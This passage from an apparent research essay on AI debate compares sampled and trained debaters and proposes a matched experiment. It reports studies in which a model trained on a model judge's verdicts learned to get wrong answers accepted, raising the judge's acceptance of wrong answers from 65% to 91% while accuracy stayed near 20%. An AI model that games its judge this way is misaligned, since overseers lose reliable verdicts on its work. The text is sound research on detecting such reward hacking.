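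In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's. Such close agreement is useful when the critic aims to be accurate, as the prompted critics did. But if the critic is trained to get solutions rejected, a judge that agrees with it so closely may be particularly easily misled.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how much less reliable a judge's verdicts can become when a model is trained on them. The experimenters trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using a model judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, but only about 20% were correct at either point.

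The published error rates imply that the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers throughout, while its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The gap between these rates, which determines whether training favours correct answers, shrank from 31 percentage points to 6. When the experimenters used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become significantly more lenient.

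Testing more judges before training might not have revealed the problem, because judges may share weaknesses that become visible only once a model has learned to exploit them. The experimenters also checked the answers with judges from three model families. After one round of training, all three judges accepted the model's answer in 255 cases where at least one of them had not accepted it before. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the model's answer before training.

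In their post about the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. Their results and those of the Qwen study fit this view. Researchers should assess robustness for a particular combination of judge, rules and length of training. A test with prompted debaters covers only the start of that training.

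### The case for sampling, and its main weakness

Whether sampling is cheap, as its supporters usually say, depends on the length of the debate. Arcadia's full procedure cost about $500 per question, or about $14,000 for 28 questions, whereas a 100-step training run in the Qwen study cost about $250. Arcadia's procedure would cost roughly $25 per question without rebuttals, which account for most of the model calls.

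A better argument for sampling is that it works with frontier models. Arcadia could use Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to its weights, while researchers who want to train debaters usually have to use a weaker open model. Sampling also avoids the many settings that can spoil a reinforcement learning run, and it lets researchers vary the pressure on each player separately.

Sampling can also expose bad designs before anyone trains on them. A few hundred debates are enough to reveal that a judge accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones. Best-of-10 selection even reproduced over-optimisation on Arcadia's programming problems. A developer with ten possible sets of rules could reasonably sample debates under all ten and train with the best three.

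Sampled debaters show the start of training, and later training can reverse the early trend. In one *RLAC* run, the share of correct facts first fell from 65.3% to 64.1% because the critic had not yet learned to find obvious errors, then rose to 88.9%. The DeepMind proposer that trained without a critic improved at first and later got worse.

Drawing more samples from the original model doesn't solve this problem, and Arcadia acknowledges that the link between best-of-N and training is subtle with two players.

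Best-of-N sampling is more useful for rejecting a debate design than for approving one. A judge that performs well against the best of ten sampled arguments has passed a fairly easy test, and may still fail once the debaters have been trained for a few hundred updates.

### A matched experiment

To separate the effect of training from everything else in the table, researchers would need to keep the model, the problems, the judge and the debate rules the same and change only how they produce the players. The experiment needs four main arms:

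- **Prompted:** the original model plays both roles.
- **Best-of-N:** the same model plays both roles, with selection for one or both players.
- **Frozen critic:** the proposer trains against an exact copy of the original model.
- **Co-trained:** both players train together.

A further run with the judge's verdicts but no critic would provide a floor, and another with rewards based on the true answers would provide a ceiling. The proposer should have the same learning rate and number of updates in every trained arm, which was not the case at DeepMind. The model should start out solving about half of the problems, so the proposer has room to improve and the critic has real errors to find.

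Trained and sampled debaters should first be compared at equal win rates, because ten samples and ten training steps are not equivalent amounts of optimisation. All the proposers should face the same reference critic, one that none of them met in training.

Suppose best-of-10 selection raises the win rate against this critic from 50% to 70%. The researchers would then find the point at which each trained proposer also wins 70% of its debates, and compare how often the proposers are correct. If the best-of-10 proposer is right 66% of the time and the trained ones 65% and 67%, selection is a good substitute for training up to a 70% win rate. If the trained proposers are right only 55% of the time, they have probably learned to persuade the judge in ways that selection did not produce.

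The second comparison requires training to continue long after accuracy has levelled off. Throughout training, researchers would track the proposer's accuracy and how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. They could then train new critics against each final proposer to look for weaknesses that its usual opponent had stopped exploiting.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Selection matches training at equal win rates, and its trend continues in long runs | Best-of-N as a substitute for training |
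| Selection matches training at equal win rates, but long runs depart from its trend | Best-of-N as a test of early training only |
| Accuracy is the same with frozen and co-trained critics, even in long runs | A prompted critic is enough |
| Accuracy falls with a frozen critic and holds with a co-trained one | The critic has to train too |
| Accuracy holds with a frozen critic and falls with a co-trained one | Training the critic does more harm than good under these rules |

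Several studies have run parts of this experiment. Radhakrishnan applied both PPO and best-of-N selection to Claude 2 on the same questions, but assigned the debaters sides and, in the full version, also trained the judge. *RLAC* compared frozen and trained critics, but used a validator instead of a judge. DeepMind compared a co-trained critic to two alternatives, no critic and rewards based on the true answers, but gave no figures for its frozen critics.

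The matched experiment would need many problems, because the differences may be small. If each arm used different problems, researchers would need about 7,500 per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points at about 74% accuracy. Testing every arm on the same problems would reduce that number. Researchers would also need several runs per arm.

At the Qwen study's price of about $2.50 per step, three 1,000-step runs for each of the four kinds of training would cost about $30,000. Longer private reasoning would raise the cost, and the runs without a critic would be cheaper. A small research group could afford this, but the result would apply to an open model and might not hold for the frontier models that Arcadia was able to sample.
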